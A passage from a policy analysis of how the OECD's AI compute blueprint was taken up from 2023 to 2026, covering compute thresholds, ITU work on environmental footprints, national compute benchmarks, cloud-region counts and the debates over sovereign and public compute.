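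President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other governments still use compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test spares small companies, but revenue measures danger no better than compute does. Neither law includes the order's requirement to report large computing clusters. The blueprint does not propose a threshold, so it cannot be the source of any of these.

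### The environmental footprint in later work

Research on AI's environmental impact has continued with little visible use of the footprint report. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, published a major review, *Measuring what matters*, in 2025. It covers training, inference and the supply chain, but does not list the footprint report among its sources.

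One paper on the list, the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2025), is indirectly linked to the OECD. It came out of meetings between three standards bodies, including the ITU, in partnership with the OECD and UNESCO, and the Coalition later updated it for the AI Impact Summit. The OECD was therefore still involved in the subject, but the partnership does not show that anyone used its 2022 report.

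The standard way to calculate training emissions is to multiply the energy the computers use by the data centre's power usage effectiveness, which accounts for cooling and other overheads, and then by the carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour of local electricity. If the computers use one million kilowatt-hours and the data centre's power usage effectiveness is 1.2, the ITU's example figures for electricity give 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide in France and 960 tonnes in Poland.

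AI's emissions are hard to assess because developers rarely publish their energy use. Assessors often estimate it from the rated power of the GPUs and may leave out other processors, memory and networks. They also disagree about what counts as training. Many include only the final run, although the experiments before it can cause more emissions in total. Assessors report results per token (a short piece of text), per request or per user session, which makes them hard to compare.

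The ITU found seven persistent gaps, several of which match the OECD's concerns of 2022: a lack of common standards, too little measured data and too much attention to carbon. Anyone who tried to measure AI's footprint would probably encounter the same problems, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the OECD influenced the ITU. The OECD also wanted data on countries as well as individual models, while the ITU mostly examined the impact of a model or a single request. Those figures could be added up to a national total only if nearly every operator reported them in the same way.

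The follow-up, the ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2026), does not mention the OECD either. It presents tools from a hackathon, an event at which teams build prototypes in a short time, and proposes a set of indicators. The gaps of 2025 all remain in some form:

| Gap | Situation in 2025 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured energy use | Mostly estimates | Sensor prototypes and a calculator |
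| Units and definitions | Differ from study to study | Proposed indicators, but no agreed standard |
| Inference and user behaviour | Often overlooked | A prototype that estimates the impact of each request |
| Water | Little consistent data | A prototype that simulates data centre cooling |
| Supply chain and electronic waste | Often left out | Further work |

The prototypes may be useful for teaching or small laboratories, but the ITU gives no evidence that they are accurate in large commercial data centres. The calculator also relies on the rated power of GPUs and regional electricity figures, the kind of estimate the ITU had criticised a year earlier. The ITU calls hardware manufacturing and electronic waste "future reporting priorities", more than three years after the OECD asked governments to look beyond the energy use and carbon emissions from running the machines.

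## Sovereign AI and the attempt to count national compute, 2023 to 2026

The blueprint was more useful to people who wanted to compare countries than to researchers who wanted to regulate AI. Two groups openly built on it: the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, and a team of OECD staff and Oxford researchers. Meanwhile, more governments were pursuing sovereign AI, which means national control of the AI systems a country depends on, or of the computing power behind them.

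### The Tony Blair Institute's benchmark

The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) compares 55 countries on 25 indicators, using data from the research firm Omdia. The institute cites the blueprint for its definition of compute and its framework, but changes both. The definition keeps the OECD's idea of a stack of hardware and software but drops the restriction to AI, so computers that forecast the weather also count. The framework adds topics such as power cuts, undersea cables and training courses. This is substantive use, although the institute also credits the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, for part of the definition and mentions other similar frameworks.

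The results show large gaps between countries. The United States had 29.3 million installed servers and China had 15.8 million. In 47% of the countries, none of the three largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) offered local machines suited to machine learning.

The wider definition counts all servers together, although the OECD had asked governments to separate AI from general-purpose computing. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) reports that Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Canada were replacing large numbers of inefficient servers with fewer machines designed for AI. A country's server count can therefore fall while its AI capacity rises. The new edition covers 67 countries, drops seven of the old indicators and adds four, so a country's results may not be directly comparable between the two years.

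The 2023 report advises countries with little compute to review their national capacity alongside their AI strategy, which is close to the blueprint's main advice. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the UK was the only country to conduct a comprehensive review, which began before the blueprint came out.

### Counting cloud regions

In October 2025 the OECD put part of the blueprint's data framework into practice. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that the OECD summarises in *The geography of AI compute*. Celine Caira, one of the paper's five authors, had led the drafting of the blueprint.

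They chose the public cloud, meaning machines that anyone can rent, partly because cloud companies publish what they offer. The method has four steps:

1. Select the providers. The researchers chose nine companies that together receive more than 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services.
2. List each company's cloud regions, the places where it runs groups of data centres, from its website and customer interface.
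3. Record which types of AI chip customers can rent in each region.
4. Add up the results by country, and class each country by what its chips can do.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) introduced the names of the classes with an earlier count. A "Compute North" country hosts chips suitable for training advanced models. A "Compute South" country has chips more useful for running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" has no AI chips in the public cloud.

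A 2023 pilot covering six providers found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. According to the OECD, 13 of its 38 members hosted chips suitable for training, and another four had chips only for running models. The pilot found neither kind in the other 21. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that Oxford researchers later counted 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the infrastructure to train AI.

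"Desert" is slightly misleading, because a company in such a country can still rent chips abroad over the internet. The OECD gives three reasons why location matters anyway: nearby machines respond faster, data centres can bring jobs and investment, and a government can enforce its rules on machines within its borders.

The method's main weakness is that it does not count chips. A region with a few hundred suitable chips counts as much as one with 100,000. In the early data, China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, but TIME reported that customers could rent NVIDIA's H100, then a leading AI chip, in eight American regions and no Chinese ones. This comparison covers only what the cloud companies listed, so China may still have had H100s.

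The method also leaves out the clusters that AI companies build for themselves and the supercomputers that governments fund. The British total, for example, excludes Isambard-AI. The method also omits smaller cloud companies, so a country that relies on a local provider may appear to have less compute than it does.

The OECD has since automated its data collection with software that queries seven providers and counts availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region. The software sorts chips into four tiers, from those that can train models to those unsuitable for AI, and gives each zone the tier of its best chip. This method is more detailed, but the top tier is very broad, including both NVIDIA's A40, which dates from 2020, and the far more powerful B300. Google's TPU v3 appears in both of the top two tiers. The OECD also publishes the share of a country's zones in each tier.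 A country whose only zone offered one type of top-tier chip would score 100% in that tier, while a country with dozens of such zones could score lower. The new totals are not comparable with the earlier ones because the providers and units have changed.

The project therefore addresses part of the blueprint's third question, how a country compares with others. It does not measure how much compute a country has or needs, and the OECD warns against treating the results as a definitive measure of success.

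Lehdonvirta and colleagues intended their data to feed into a broader index, which the OECD (2026) published in February 2026 as the OECD.AI Index. It uses 28 indicators to track how well countries carry out the OECD's 2019 AI recommendation. The Index combines existing data from the OECD's AI website, where the cloud counts appear, with new measures. It probably uses the cloud counts, but the OECD's announcement does not list the indicators.

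### What counts as domestic?

The blueprint lets each government decide which compute to count as its own. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI compute sovereignty*, show how much the count depends on that choice. They ask where the machines are, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. A country can host many machines even if its companies own none of the data centres and supply none of the chips.

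The United States and China can both compel their companies to hand over data stored in other countries, so a data centre that one of these companies runs abroad can be subject to the laws of two governments at once.

Suppose a small country hosts two cloud regions. An American company owns one, which has 6,000 AI chips. The other has 4,000 chips, and its owner is from a country that makes no legal claim to data stored abroad. Foreign customers use 70% of the chips in both regions. Local researchers and firms also rent 3,000 chips in a neighbouring country from a foreign company. How much AI compute does the country have?

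| Rule for counting | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Machines within the country | 10,000 |
| Machines that domestic companies or the state own | 0 |
| Machines subject to domestic law | 10,000 |
| Machines subject only to domestic law | 4,000 |
| Machines that local users actually rent, at home or abroad | 6,000 |

All of these answers are correct. The OECD's suggestion that capacity could be "sovereign" if it is subject to domestic law gives 10,000. Counting the machines in the country gives the same number, and neither method accounts for the American government's legal reach. The cloud-region method would report two regions but not the number of chips.

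The choice of rule also affects what the government is likely to do. A minister who wants a national supercomputer could cite the blueprint to say that the country owns no chips, while a cloud company could cite it to say that the country already has 10,000. The last row is the most relevant for most researchers and small firms because it shows what they can use today. Ownership and law matter more for a hospital or an army that must keep working during a dispute with a foreign government.

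### How concentrated is AI compute?

In July 2026, The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reported that two countries hold about 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems. The figure comes from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 experts who serve independently of their governments. The panel's figure refers more specifically to the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, which had 75% of their computing power in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world.

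The 90% is therefore a share of only the largest known clusters, based on where the machines are rather than who owns them. The Tony Blair Institute noted in 2024 that China no longer declared new supercomputers to the Top500 list, so the true Chinese share may be higher.

The United States and China host nearly half of the cloud regions with GPUs, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South*. This is compatible with the 90% figure because the regions elsewhere can be numerous but small, and because the cloud data leave out private clusters. The 90% figure is the better guide to who can train the largest models, while the count of regions is more useful for judging where start-ups can rent GPUs locally.

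Other parts of the industry are also concentrated. The United Nations panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. NVIDIA has at least 80% of the world market for AI chip design, and ASML and TSMC are just as dominant in their own parts of the supply chain. A government that buys its own supercomputer will usually depend on all three companies.

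### The arguments over public compute

Most people accept that compute is concentrated, but they disagree about what other governments should do. The blueprint does not settle this, because it allows for both national machines and commercial partnerships. In 2025 the OECD again left the choice open, listing sovereign supercomputers, deals with cloud companies and shared facilities abroad as options.

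The best argument for a national machine is that a foreign supplier cannot switch it off. The United Nations panel warns of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and considers domestic compute increasingly necessary for a country's autonomy and security. Here the panel cites newer work than the blueprint, including the OECD.AI Index on what AI capacity consists of and Hawkins and colleagues on the growing market for sovereign infrastructure.

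Critics reply that the independence is partly an illusion. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that no country can be fully self-sufficient, and *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that leading models depend on data, cloud services and supply chains from many countries. This objection is strong against any government that promises complete independence, but weaker against a modest national reserve, because chips a country already owns will keep working for years after a supplier stops selling new ones.

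A government can instead rely on commercial clouds, which saves it the cost of building a data centre and replacing the chips every few years. In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute argued that the countries with the strongest relationships with large technology companies would be best placed to provide compute. In its 2024 report, the Institute told leaders to consider where to "cede elements of sovereign power" in return for more compute, and criticised the idea of sovereign compute for discouraging countries from sharing data and machines.

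Cloud and chip companies have responded to fears of dependence by selling products that promise sovereignty. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, stands to gain from its chief executive's claim that "every country needs sovereign AI". Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls the wider business "sovereignty as a service". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey by Stanford University's AI policy and research institute, HAI, finds that these products can increase domestic control over machines and data but often only rearrange the dependence. Renting compute is sensible for work that could survive an interruption, but a poor choice for services a country could not do without, unless the government has a fallback.

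Mid-sized countries could also pool their resources. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes this for every country except the United States and China, because the others cannot afford to build everything themselves. They would share enough compute to make their dependence reversible and their AI rules credible, since a foreign company may ignore a government's rules if the government has no alternative to the company's services. The Tony Blair Institute had recommended regional sharing in 2023. It took its definition and framework from the blueprint but modeled pooling on the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which European countries use to fund supercomputers together.

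Pooling would not produce a third superpower, since by the United Nations panel's figures all the large clusters outside the United States and China together have less than a seventh of the American computing power. The Portulans proposal is only for a fallback, though, so control is a more serious difficulty than size. The members would have to agree on who gets priority in a crisis, and the country that hosts the machines could still cut off the others. A shared supercomputer would also be in a foreign country for every member except the host, which again raises the question of what to count as domestic.

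All three options leave open who will benefit. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examine this with the help of interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. They define public compute as any scheme that uses government money to give particular groups access to compute, and distinguish four types:

| Type | Example | Main risk |
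|---|---|---|
| General-purpose public machines | US Department of Energy supercomputers | Spreading the money too thinly |
| Public machines for AI | The UK's AIRR | Strengthening existing monopolies |
| Networks of smaller facilities | India's Open Cloud Compute | Untested on a very large scale |
| Vouchers for commercial clouds | The IndiaAI mission | Subsidising the dominant companies |

The types overlap. Davies and Vipra list the American NAIRR as direct public provision, but its pilot depends partly on computing time that technology companies donate.

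Davies and Vipra worry mainly that public money will end up benefiting the companies that already dominate AI, either because the government buys their chips and cloud services or because they influence the policy. They recommend protecting policy decisions from lobbying, attaching conditions to access and considering other measures against market concentration. They want the conditions so that the public gets more in return for its money, whereas Whittlestone and colleagues wanted them in 2023 to prevent dangerous uses of AI.

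Davies and Vipra make a useful addition to the blueprint. The OECD asks whether researchers and firms can get access to compute, and Davies and Vipra also ask who profits from it. They find that most existing schemes mainly serve researchers, which they regard as a limitation, but good research can be a public benefit in itself. One could also object that conditions mean paperwork and delay, and that nobody can reliably predict which research will benefit the public. Davies and Vipra take their description of compute from *Computational Power and AI*, an AI Now Institute report that Vipra co-wrote, and not from the OECD.
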